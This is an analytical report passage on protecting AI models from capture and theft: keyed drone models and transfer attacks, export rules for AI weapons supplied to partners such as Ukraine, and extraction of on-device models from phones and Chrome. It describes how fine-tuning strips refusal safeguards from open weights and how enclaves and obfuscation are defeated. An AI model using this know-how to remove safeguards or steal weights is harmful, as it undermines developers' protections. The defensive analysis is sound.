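Giving every drone its own key might protect the rest of the fleet when one drone is captured, though not the captured drone itself. Taran and colleagues suggested this for self-driving cars in 2018, and the 2023 paper on whole-network retraining tested something close to it. The attacker trained a model with a guessed key and used it to attack a model with the real one, much as an enemy would use a captured drone against the rest of the fleet. The table shows roughly what share of correct answers the attack turned into wrong ones. LoRA, the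 method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones.

| Block size | Whole network retrained for each key | Cheaper retraining (LoRA) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 pixels | 2% | 36% |
| 8 × 8 pixels | 2% | 90% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 3% | 99% |

With full retraining, the transfer rate is lower than for almost any of the mixed fleets described earlier. Models given only limited retraining mostly fail on the same pictures, even when their keys differ. MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that limited retraining does not fully adapt the network's first layer to the shuffle.

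The 2 to 3% probably understates what an enemy could do, because the attackers used only the public starting model and substitutes with guessed keys. Rusu and colleagues tried a wider range of substitutes against their own design. Attacks made with ten guessed-key substitutes reduced its accuracy from 93% to 76%, but attacks made with a single adversarially trained substitute reduced it to 39%. An attacker can prepare such a substitute without capturing a drone or guessing a key, so giving each drone its own key does not stop this attack.

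Several captures would also help the enemy. In the test of secret first and last layers, attacks that combined five guessed keys succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 8% for attacks that used one.

The computing cost of full retraining would be tolerable for a $5,000 Hornet but not for a $500 FPV drone. At 110 launches a day, the Hornet's summer rate, retraining would take 6,600 processor-hours a day, or 275 A100s running continuously. At an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, that is $120 per drone. A small truck detector should need less computing than the large classifier in the experiment.

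Testing is a bigger obstacle. A developer needs hundreds of flights to detect a moderate fall in a model's hit rate, and a model made for one single-use drone flies only once. The developer could check each model on recorded pictures, but every drone would attack with a model that had never flown.

Using one key per mission, with the same model on every drone, would reduce the number of models, but a force that flies 20 missions a day would still need 20 new models daily. Mixing a handful of tested, keyed models across the fleet would be more practical. The keys would then be one way of making the models fail differently, and the developer would have to compare them with simpler methods, such as changing the architecture. That comparison should include attacks from hardened substitutes, which did the most damage of any single substitute that Rusu and colleagues tried.

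## Supplying AI-enabled weapons to partner militaries

An army that builds its own drones gets the benefit of using them and also bears the harm if the enemy captures the model. When one country supplies another, the recipient gets the benefit but the supplier bears much of the harm, which may come years later in a different war if the enemy learns the technology. The recipient also decides where to store the drones, when to fly them and whether to send anyone after one that has fallen. A Ukrainian commander, for example, has little reason to risk two soldiers to burn a fallen drone's computer so that American drones will work better in the Pacific.

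### How a partner can lose the technology

A supplier has to consider four kinds of loss, which call for different precautions.

| Route | What gets out | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Battlefield capture | A fallen drone, often damaged | Put less on the drone |
| Espionage | Clean copies of files from the partner's servers or tablets | Give the partner fewer files |
| Resale or theft from a depot | Working drones, perhaps with codes and manuals | Count the drones and inspect the depots |
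| Unauthorised study by the partner | Whatever its engineers can learn from working drones | Locks that the partner cannot open |

The Sidewinder missile may have leaked by two of these routes, battlefield capture from Taiwan and espionage in Sweden.

The risk of espionage grows with the number of partners. If the supplier and five recipients each have an independent 5% chance of losing the model files to a spy, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The risk of battlefield capture depends much more on which partners are fighting, because an enemy can capture the model from a single partner at war within weeks and compromise it for all the others.

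The partner's crews have the launch key, so it does not protect the model from the partner. To stop the partner's engineers from reading the weights, the supplier has to put the key in a tamper-resistant chip or keep control of the key itself. Either measure can also prevent the partner from repairing the software or connecting it to its own systems, so a supplier that trusts its partner may prefer to use neither.

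### The Gray Eagle

In June 2022 the Biden administration was planning to sell Ukraine four MQ-1C Gray Eagles, large American drones that can each carry four Hellfire missiles. The White House had approved the plan, but the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that guards advanced technology, then objected that Russia might get hold of the radar and surveillance equipment. Stone (2022), in *U.S. drone sale to Ukraine hits snag*, cites sources who said the initial review had overlooked this danger. The Pentagon could replace the sensors with less sophisticated ones, but that might take months.

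A pilot flies the Gray Eagle remotely, and the dispute was about its sensors rather than a trained model. The Intercept (2022) reports that one of these sensors was a targeting and surveillance system made by Raytheon, and that the United States had never approved a foreign sale of the drone.

A reusable drone risks capture on every flight, so even with only four drones, the loss of one could be likely. If each flew 50 missions with a 1% chance of capture per mission, the chance of at least one being captured would be about 87%. At 0.1% per mission, it would be 18%. The figure would have depended on Russian air defences, and The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reapers Offered To Ukraine For $1, But Relevancy Questions Remain* questions how useful such vulnerable drones would have been in contested airspace.

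Sixteen senators from both parties pressed for the transfer in November. They argued that armed drones could attack the Russian warships blockading Ukraine's ports, and that the Pentagon could swap the sensitive sensors for ones it had already cleared for partners (Defense News, *Senators urge Pentagon to send advanced Gray Eagle drones to Ukraine*, 2022). They also complained that the drone had been under consideration through 24 aid packages (Office of Senator Susan Collins, *Senator Collins Joins 16 Bipartisan Senators in Urging Action on Ukraine’s Request*). Hudson Institute's *Uncrewed Airpower Is Ukraine’s Path to Long-Term Security* adds that Ukraine's existing weapons could protect its shipping for only about a quarter of the journey through the Black Sea, while armed MQ-1s could cover the whole route.

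The transfer faced obstacles besides fear of capture. According to Defense News, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had decided against the transfer because strikes on Russian territory might escalate the war. The Pentagon replied that it had ruled nothing out but had to consider the effect on the US Army, which was originally due to receive the four drones.

The manufacturer, General Atomics, later offered Ukraine two of its larger MQ-9 Reapers for a symbolic $1. Its chief executive said the company had discussed the offer "endlessly at every level" of the federal government, Australian Defence Magazine reports. By October 2023 the company had added spare parts, technical support and some satellite data, but the Pentagon had not yet approved the deal, according to Breaking Defense's *General Atomics made improved offer to Ukraine for MQ-9 Reaper UAVs* (2023). A General Atomics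 executive argued that the delivery of F-16 fighters was weakening the reasons to refuse.

The Pentagon had meanwhile approved several smaller drones, including the Switchblade, the Altius and the ScanEagle. The ScanEagle was easy to approve because Iran had already copied it. Favoring smaller drones is consistent with a fear of capture, but also with a fear of escalation, because small drones could not strike as far into Russia. By November 2022, the Pentagon was studying modifications to the Gray Eagle. The larger drones had still not been approved a year later, which suggests that replacing the sensors would not have been enough to secure approval, unless the modifications turned out to be harder than the senators expected.

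### What the American rules require

The United States publishes unusually detailed rules on arms transfers. The Pentagon reviews the security risks, but only the State and Commerce departments can authorise a transfer, according to the Pentagon's university for security cooperation staff (DSCU, 2024).

DSCA's *Incorporation of Guidance on Releasability Requirements Prior to Arms Export Control Act* (2026), a memo from the agency that manages government-to-government arms sales, lists more than a dozen kinds of technology release review, including those for classified information, encryption equipment and night vision. Officials must complete many of these reviews before notifying Congress of a sale, and the rest before making the buyer an offer.

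A drone's model could qualify as critical program information, the official term for capabilities whose compromise would undermine American military superiority. The definition in DSCA's *Technology Transfer and Disclosure* includes software algorithms. Officials may not offer a weapon containing such information until the Pentagon's anti-tamper office has approved a protection plan in writing. A programme without a plan must submit one at least 60 days before the planned offer. Testers must finish checking the protection 60 days before the hardware leaves the country.

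An export version leaves out or replaces parts that the supplier cannot risk losing. A Gray Eagle with simpler sensors would have been one example. The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), the directive behind the anti-tamper rules, applies to both domestic and export versions. One of its stated aims is to support foreign sales while protecting the technology.

After delivery, American officials check how the recipient uses and stores the weapon, which the rules call end-use monitoring. The recipient has to agree to four conditions, set out in DSCA's *End Use Monitoring (EUM)*:

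- use the weapon only for its intended purpose;
- protect it about as well as the United States would;
- get written consent before passing it to anyone else;
- let American representatives observe its use.

For most weapons, American staff in the recipient country record what they observe at least once a quarter. Enhanced monitoring adds inspections of storage sites and annual inventories by serial number. DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (2026) lists three grounds for enhanced monitoring: critical program information, built-in cryptography and a high risk of diversion to someone the supplier did not approve. In some war zones, officials count each weapon before it enters the area and may then rely on the recipient's own records.

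### Thousands of drones at a time

Ukraine now receives foreign AI-guided drones in much larger numbers. They include the American-made Hornet, whose maker, Perennial Autonomy, belongs to former Google head Eric Schmidt, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). A private company may therefore control the drone's updates. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits. Auterion and the Ukrainian company Airlogix have also begun production in Germany of more than 5,000 long-range strike drones for Ukraine (Militarnyi's *German Auterion and Ukrainian Airlogix Begin Production of 5,000+ Drones for Ukraine* (2026)), though it is unclear how much of their guidance relies on AI.

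Transfers to Taiwan have been smaller. In June 2024 the US State Department approved the sale of up to 291 Altius 600M-V and 720 Switchblade 300 attack drones for about $360 million. The announcements listed quantities and prices but not who would control the software. The terms for software control of the drones sent to Ukraine are mostly unpublished too.

The United States also buys weapons from its partners. *U.S. Orders Additional 1,320 Ukrainian F10 FPV Drones* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the US military has ordered another 1,320 F10 attack drones from the Ukrainian company F-Drones.

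Release reviews can handle large numbers of weapons because officials review each type of weapon, not every copy. But the reviews are slow, and one that takes months may finish after the manufacturer has changed the weapon's camera and computer. Officials could save time by approving limits in advance, such as which sensors an exported drone may carry and which categories of target it may attack, and letting the manufacturer change anything within those limits.

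Anti-tamper rules work at scale if the approved plan covers how a drone protects any model loaded onto it. If every new model needed its own plan and a 60-day wait, models could not be replaced monthly. The 60-day rule on testing refers to hardware exports, so it probably does not apply to each software update. A supplier should confirm this before promising monthly updates.

Export versions are the easiest to use in large numbers, because the protection does not depend on anything the recipient does after delivery.

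End-use monitoring is less useful for cheap drones because most would fly within months of delivery, so an annual inventory would find few of them. A launch record also doesn't establish whether a drone exploded or landed intact in a Russian field. Counting the drones would be manageable. At the Hornet's summer rate, Ukraine would receive about 40,000 a year, which two people working full time could scan if each scan took five minutes. Monitoring can still show that 200 drones have disappeared from a depot, which makes it a reasonable precaution against resale. The Forum on the Arms Trade carries an argument that transfers to Ukraine pose significant challenges for monitoring and call for new practices.

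### Who supplies the model

Export rules for electronic warfare already deal with a similar problem. A radar warning receiver needs a data file that describes enemy radars, much as a drone needs a model that recognises enemy vehicles. The file must be updated when the enemy changes its equipment. Under the rules of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the United States can give the buyer a database for reprogramming the receiver in its own country, or send the database to an American facility that produces the file. The buyer can also use its own measurements, and the receiver then does not need the usual certification that it can protect American data.

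A drone supplier has similar choices.

| Arrangement | What the supplier loses if the enemy captures the model | What the recipient depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model | The weaker model, and perhaps clues to the better one | The supplier's willingness to improve it |
| The current model, replaced often | The current model, until the next replacement | A steady flow of updates |
| A model that the recipient trains | Little beyond the hardware and supporting code | Its own data and engineers, and the supplier's hardware |

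If the supplier exports a weaker model as a precaution against capture, the recipient will miss more targets. If the supplier's own model hits 60% of the time and the export model 45%, the recipient needs a third more drones for the same number of hits. A force launching 3,300 drones a month at $5,000 each would have to spend an extra $5.5 million a month.

A weaker export model also protects the supplier only partly. It gives a captor less to copy, but if the supplier made it by shrinking its best model or by training on part of the same data, both models may fail on the same images. The enemy could then use the export model to prepare countermeasures against the better one. The supplier should test for shared failures before the transfer, as a developer would with two successive versions.

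Narrowing a model is often better than weakening it. A drone for Ukraine does not need to recognise Chinese landing ships, so the supplier can leave them out of the training data without making the drone any less effective for Ukraine.

**Supplying the current model and replacing it often** gives the recipient the best performance, but the supplier can stop the updates. In the earlier example, the enemy has a countermeasure ready on day 55. If an update due on day 30 never came, the recipient's drones would start hitting fewer targets 25 days later. An enemy that used AI to finish the countermeasure by day 28 would be ready two days before the update was due.

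Ukraine has good reason to worry that a supplier will stop supporting it. CSIS lists China's ban on selling Ukraine key drone and microelectronic components among the pressures that shaped the Ukrainian drone industry. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week. A supplier may also stop for non-political reasons, such as going bankrupt or needing its engineers for its own war.

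Some precautions against capture increase the recipient's dependence on the supplier. If a drone cannot fly with a model more than 45 days old, or needs a launch key from the supplier, the supplier can ground the whole fleet by withholding updates or keys. Without such locks, the drones would keep working after updates stopped, though they would gradually become easier to counter. A recipient could reasonably accept updates from abroad but insist on controlling the launch keys and removing any expiry date.

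The supplier could also deliver two or three spare models in advance, each encrypted, with the keys kept in the recipient's defence ministry. That would cover a few months' interruption. The spares would not be trained on decoys that appeared in the meantime, and a spy who got the keys would have several models at once.

**If the recipient trains the model**, it decides when to update, and the supplier has no recognition model to lose. Any weakness the enemy finds is in the recipient's model and not the supplier's, unless both started from the same base network. But the supplier gives up control over which targets the drone recognises and how carefully it is tested.

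Ukraine can do this because it has combat footage and engineers. It has so much footage that British companies now want access to it, which leaves them partly dependent on the country they supply. Taiwan has no comparable footage of a war with China. It could photograph Chinese ships in peacetime and film exercises, but it would probably want to start with a supplier's model.

The two governments can also divide responsibility for the software. The supplier could provide navigation and terminal guidance, which capture compromises least, while the recipient trains the recognition model, which needs the most frequent changes. A break in the supplier's updates would then do less harm.

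### Can suppliers share a weapon designed for capture more freely?

If a drone stays useful after an enemy captures its model, the supplier risks less by giving the drone to a partner. As an invented example, suppose a supplier keeps 5,000 drones and gives another 5,000 to a partner at war. The drones hit their targets 40% of the time, and the supplier estimates a 10% chance of later fighting an enemy that has the captured model.

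| Hit rate after capture | Supplier's average loss | Partner's hits, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 hits | 1,500 |
| 4% | 180 hits | 200 |

The supplier's loss in the top row is 10% of the 500 hits it would miss in its own war. It would refuse the transfer only if it valued its own hits 30 times as highly as the partner's. With the badly designed drone in the bottom row, it would refuse if it valued its own hits even slightly more than the partner's. Both rows are pessimistic, because the table assumes that the enemy has its countermeasure from the partner's first launch and that the supplier never replaces its own model.

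The argument assumes that the supplier has measured the hit rate against an enemy that has the model's weights. That enemy may also have had far longer to prepare than in the earlier examples. If the supplier is at peace and its drones have never left their depots, it has only theft to fear until a partner uses the same model in a war. After that, a future opponent could have years to study a captured copy. In return, if the partner shares its footage, the supplier learns which countermeasures the enemy tries and can train new models before it has to fight a war of its own.

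The table also leaves out the harm from an enemy copying the model. Sharing is easiest when the model is no better than what the enemy already has, because the enemy would then gain little by copying it.

Suppliers also have reasons to refuse other than the loss of technology. Even if the Gray Eagles had carried sensors the Pentagon was willing to lose, they could still have been used to strike Russia, and the US Army would still have had four fewer drones.

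Designing for capture does not prevent resale, and could make it more tempting if the supplier removes the access codes along with the secrets. An FPV drone with no secret parts can still kill someone, and it fits in a rucksack. It therefore comes close to the third ground for enhanced monitoring, which covers portable, easily hidden weapons that terrorists could use. The supplier would still need to count the drones in the depot, even if it no longer worried about the model.

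## Capable AI models on phones, computers and other devices

A phone that recognises faces without an internet connection has the model in its storage, and the phone's owner can study it for as long as they like. Like a drone designer, the model's developer therefore has to consider what happens when someone hostile has the model. Capture is more likely than on a battlefield, because an attacker can buy a phone or download the app. If a model is on 100 million phones and one owner in 10 million reads it, the expected number of captures is 10, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%.

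### How well apps protect their models

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) was the first large survey. Among 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores, the researchers found 1,468 that ran models on the phone, for tasks such as checking faces and reading bank cards. Of these, 41% did not encrypt the model. When an app did encrypt its model, the researchers ran the app on their own phone and looked for the decrypted copy. They report that this worked in 66% of cases. Eighteen of the extracted models were shared among 347 apps, probably because developers buy face recognition from a few suppliers.

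Later surveys are no more reassuring, but they used different samples and methods, so they don't establish a trend. The 2026 review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* cites a study that extracted 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. It also describes an automated tool that made the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps usable by someone other than their owner.

Apple builds hundreds of small models into its operating systems for tasks such as sorting text messages and predicting when a battery will finish charging. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) found readable weights in 368 of 1,137 model files, about a third. Part of that finding depends on a loose test for what counts as weights, and a stricter test reduces the amount of readable data from 370 to 177 megabytes. Apple may well have decided that models like the battery predictor aren't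 worth hiding. The team did not report the readable weights to Apple. It did report a crash and two leaks of internal labels, and Apple replied that none of them crossed a security boundary.

A text-message filter has more in common with a target recogniser, because somebody wants to fool it. When the researchers inserted invisible characters into 20 messages, one of Apple's filters changed its label for 13 of them. A spammer can find such a trick without the model's weights by testing messages on a phone, much as a captor could test images on a drone computer that is locked but still runs. An army would take longer to apply what it learned, because it has to paint its trucks, whereas a spammer can alter a million messages in seconds.

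Models on phones that analyse camera images are harder to attack. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for models on phones, points out that the phone's user normally controls what goes into the model. Someone who has extracted a skin-cancer detector from an app still has to get an altered picture into another person's phone. An army trying to fool an enemy drone has less difficulty with this step, because it controls how its own trucks look to the drone.

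The survey also collects test results for software protections:

| Protection | Reported effect | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the weights and operations | Share of weights extracted fell from 99% to 53% | 28% more memory |
| Tying the model to one app | Stolen or altered copies stop working | Start-up work rose by 50–69%; succeeded on 37 of 43 apps |
| Hiding a mark that proves ownership | Owner could identify the model in over 80% of tests | Up to 13% lower accuracy |

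Disguising the model and checking for the right app share a weakness with encryption on a drone. The disguised model still has to produce the right answers on the attacker's phone, and the checking code runs there too. The hidden mark is useful only after a theft, when a company can sue a competitor, so it would not help a country whose enemy had copied its drone software.

### Secure areas on the chip

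Many phones and servers have a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that even the device's operating system cannot read. A developer can encrypt a model so that the chip decrypts it only there. This gives more protection than storing a key in a tamper-resistant chip, because the model also runs inside the protected area and never appears in ordinary memory.

These secure areas are small and slow, and a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, may have billions of weights. *TZ-LLM* (2025) describes a way to run a whole language model inside the secure area of a phone-type processor. According to Huang and colleagues, the protection lengthened the wait for the first word by 5 to 28% and slowed the rest of the answer by 1 to 5%. These delays are tolerable, but developers still lack standard tools for doing this across different phones.

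Other designs have the ordinary processor do the heavy arithmetic on disguised weights, so it never has the real ones. If a weight is 3, the secure area might add a secret number, 4, and pass on 7. The ordinary processor multiplies 7 by the input, say 2, and returns 14. The secure area then subtracts 4 × 2 = 8 to get 6, the correct product of 3 and 2.

But if every weight had its own random secret, the subtraction would take as much computation as the multiplication it was meant to avoid. Designers therefore use secrets with a simple structure, which take little computation to undo but give an attacker more to exploit. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness common to several such schemes from leading conferences and built close working copies of the protected models, the largest of which had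 about 1.5 billion weights. Their improved scheme limited the attacker, on average, to what someone could achieve by only querying the model. But they tested it only against their own existing attack, and they don't claim that it is secure in general.

Attackers with physical access to the hardware have also defeated secure areas that hold the entire computation. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, a cheap attack that overcame the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia but requires physical access and control of the operating system. Two similar attacks on older memory had appeared a month earlier. AMD's response, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), says the company plans no fix because its product was never meant to withstand physical attacks. The security blog objects that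 such areas are supposed to guard against attackers with physical access.

The disagreement matters a great deal for a captured or purchased device, because its new owner has physical access. The 2025 attacks were on server hardware, so they don't prove that similar attacks would work on a phone's secure area, and a phone's memory is often harder to reach. But Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting the most capable models, that the commercial makers of AI processors still exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. A developer can reasonably use a secure area to stop malicious apps and remote hackers, but should expect it only to delay a well-equipped owner, for an unknown length of time.

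### What a thief gets from a general model

The value of a delay depends on what the model can do. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts to work out how developers could protect the most capable models. It cites an estimate that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost $78 million. Someone with the weights of such a model would need little more than its architecture and the computing power to run it, which would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). For $1,000, a thief could have the model write about 150 million words, with no monitoring by the developer.

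Regular replacement protects a general model much less than it protects a target recogniser, because the general model's developer worries mainly that the thief will use the stolen copy.

Google's language model Gemini Nano is an everyday example. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) reports that Chrome downloads the model to desktop computers by default, as a file of several gigabytes, and that Google is adding an easy way to delete it. Google regularly releases new versions, and Chrome checks for them at start-up, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*. *Gemini Nano Extracted from Chrome Canary Version 128.0.6557.0*, published by a user on Hugging Face, is a copy from an early test version of Chrome, and Google's updates do not affect it.

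Google probably lost little by this. Supported Android phones offer Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, under the name Gemini Nano, according to Hugging Face's model description *Gemma 4*. RAND considers it pointless to guard individual copies of a model once the developer has made it public. The simplest way to follow Kerckhoffs's principle on a phone is to ship only what the developer would be willing to publish.

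A stolen model loses its commercial value as public ones catch up. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts the lag between open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and the best closed ones at six to twelve months, so a competitor who steals a model gains perhaps a year. The danger to the public can last much longer, depending on the model's abilities. A model that finds flaws in today's software becomes less useful to criminals as companies fix those flaws, just as a captured truck detector becomes less useful when the trucks change. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen more dangerous stays useful, because the biology doesn't change.

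### Keeping the strongest models on servers

RAND sets out five security levels, each designed to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Even the second, meant to stop opportunistic professional hackers, requires developers to store model weights only on servers, not on local devices. A developer that follows this advice for a dangerous model never has to protect it on a customer's phone. Users send questions and get answers over the internet, and the developer can watch for misuse, change the safeguards or cut off an account.

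The servers then become the target. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach its fifth security level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to work and up to $1 billion. Their draft calls for keeping the weights in isolated enclaves inside a network with no outside connection, and for physically limiting how fast data can leave each enclave.

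Such a limit works because the models are large. At 1 megabyte a second, copying a 1-terabyte model would take almost 12 days, and somebody might notice in that time. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) warns that thieves can compress the weights first. If they shrank the file to a tenth of its size, copying it would take about 28 hours. Designers should therefore set the limit according to the smallest version that would still be dangerous.

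A competitor can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Keeping weights on a server doesn't prevent distillation, though the developer can limit how many questions each customer asks. Keeping them there also doesn't protect the ideas behind the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a successor to the 2024 study, notes that a brief conversation can reveal some of them.

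OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (February 2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name, describes a "cloud-only deployment" on the American military's classified systems. OpenAI will not put its models on edge devices, meaning equipment that runs a model on the spot. One reason it gives is that such devices might allow autonomous lethal weapons to use the models. The other is that running the models in the cloud lets OpenAI check that the Pentagon respects the agreed limits. For those checks, it runs and updates classifiers, which are separate programs that look for forbidden uses. OpenAI does not give capture or theft as a reason.

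A model on a server could direct a weapon by radio or satellite for as long as the link lasted, so OpenAI overstates its case when it also argues that fully autonomous weapons would require a model on the device. The contract separately forbids the models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The cloud limit does rule out OpenAI's models for drones with no link at all, such as the later V2Us. On a phone, the same limit only makes a chatbot unavailable while there is no signal, such as for a few minutes in a tunnel.

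### Making safeguards hard to remove

Some developers want people to have the weights, for research or offline use, and try to build safeguards into the model itself. They usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. But anyone with the weights can train the model further (fine-tune it) to stop refusing.

O'Brien and colleagues found that earlier safeguards consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step adjusts the weights once. At the speed of their tests, 300 steps would take about half an hour on two data-centre processors. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing goes wrong on dangerous topics. In their tests, even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled it, so a company that adapted the model for harmless purposes could remove the safeguard by accident.

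Adversarial training in a drone model is less vulnerable to tampering after capture than a safeguard against misuse. The owner wants the drones still in service to resist altered pictures, and a captor can't change the weights on those drones by changing the captured copy. A safeguard against misuse, however, has to work on the copy that the attacker can alter. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* applies the same concern to the models that Chinese companies now publish.

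### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

People cannot extract information from a model that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by removing biology texts that might help someone make a weapon, then training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. A program picked out documents containing at least two terms from a list, and in one version a small classifier then identified the harmless ones so they could be kept. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

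The team tested the models with biology questions that experts consider related to weapons but harmless in themselves. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted relearning the material for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

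That is the best result of the three for a model already in an attacker's hands, but the attack was small. It took 17 hours on two processors, or about $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour. The filter had removed 8% of the documents in a collection of 500 billion tokens. If they were of average length, they contained about 40 billion tokens, more than 100 times what the attackers used. Much of the removed text was harmless biology, but a state that wanted the knowledge back could afford far more training than the experiment used.

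The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, and did about as well as unfiltered models when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so it complements filtering. None of the combinations withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. It is debatable how much this matters, since a person who already has the right document may not need a model to read it, but a model could still explain it to a beginner.

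Filtering training data is likely to work best for knowledge that is easy to separate from what the model needs. A chatbot for writing letters, for example, can do without advanced virology. But breaking into computers takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing software, so a filter strict enough to prevent hacking would probably leave the model bad at software work too.

### Which measures carry over from weapons

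| Purpose | Measure on a weapon | On an ordinary device |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working against people who know the model | Hardening, and tests by people with the weights | Carries over to spam filters and face recognition |
| Make an attacker's findings out of date | Regular replacement, several different models | Carries over to the same products, but does not stop the use of a stolen general model |
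| Prevent alteration | Signed software and verified start-up | Carries over, and phones already have it |
| Delay reading | Encryption, with a key that the crew supplies | Encryption carries over, but the person supplying the key may be the attacker |
| Limit what a theft gives away | A small model for one task | Carries over, and data filtering extends it to larger models |
| Prevent misuse of a copy | An access code | Weak on a device; better on a server |

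Verified start-up helps protect honest owners from tampering by other people. Agyemang and colleagues switched off the protections on a virtual iPhone and changed 16 bytes in one weight file, which reversed 7 of 8 test predictions. A normal iPhone checks its sealed storage at start-up, so such a change would not survive a restart. The check does not stop an owner from copying the model to another computer and altering it there.

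Fielding different models can even be harmful when the danger is misuse. A spammer facing ten different spam filters has to find a trick that works on all of them. But a thief who wants a dangerous chatbot needs only one working version, so fielding ten versions gives the thief more chances to steal one.

Storing as little as possible in the model is the protection that carries over best from drones to phones, because it does not depend on what happens to the device after it leaves the factory. Unlike a jammed drone, a phone can also rely on a server. Its developer can put a small model on the phone for everyday tasks and send harder questions to the server, so a thief who opens the phone gets only the small model. Users then give up some privacy on the harder questions, and those features don't work without a connection.
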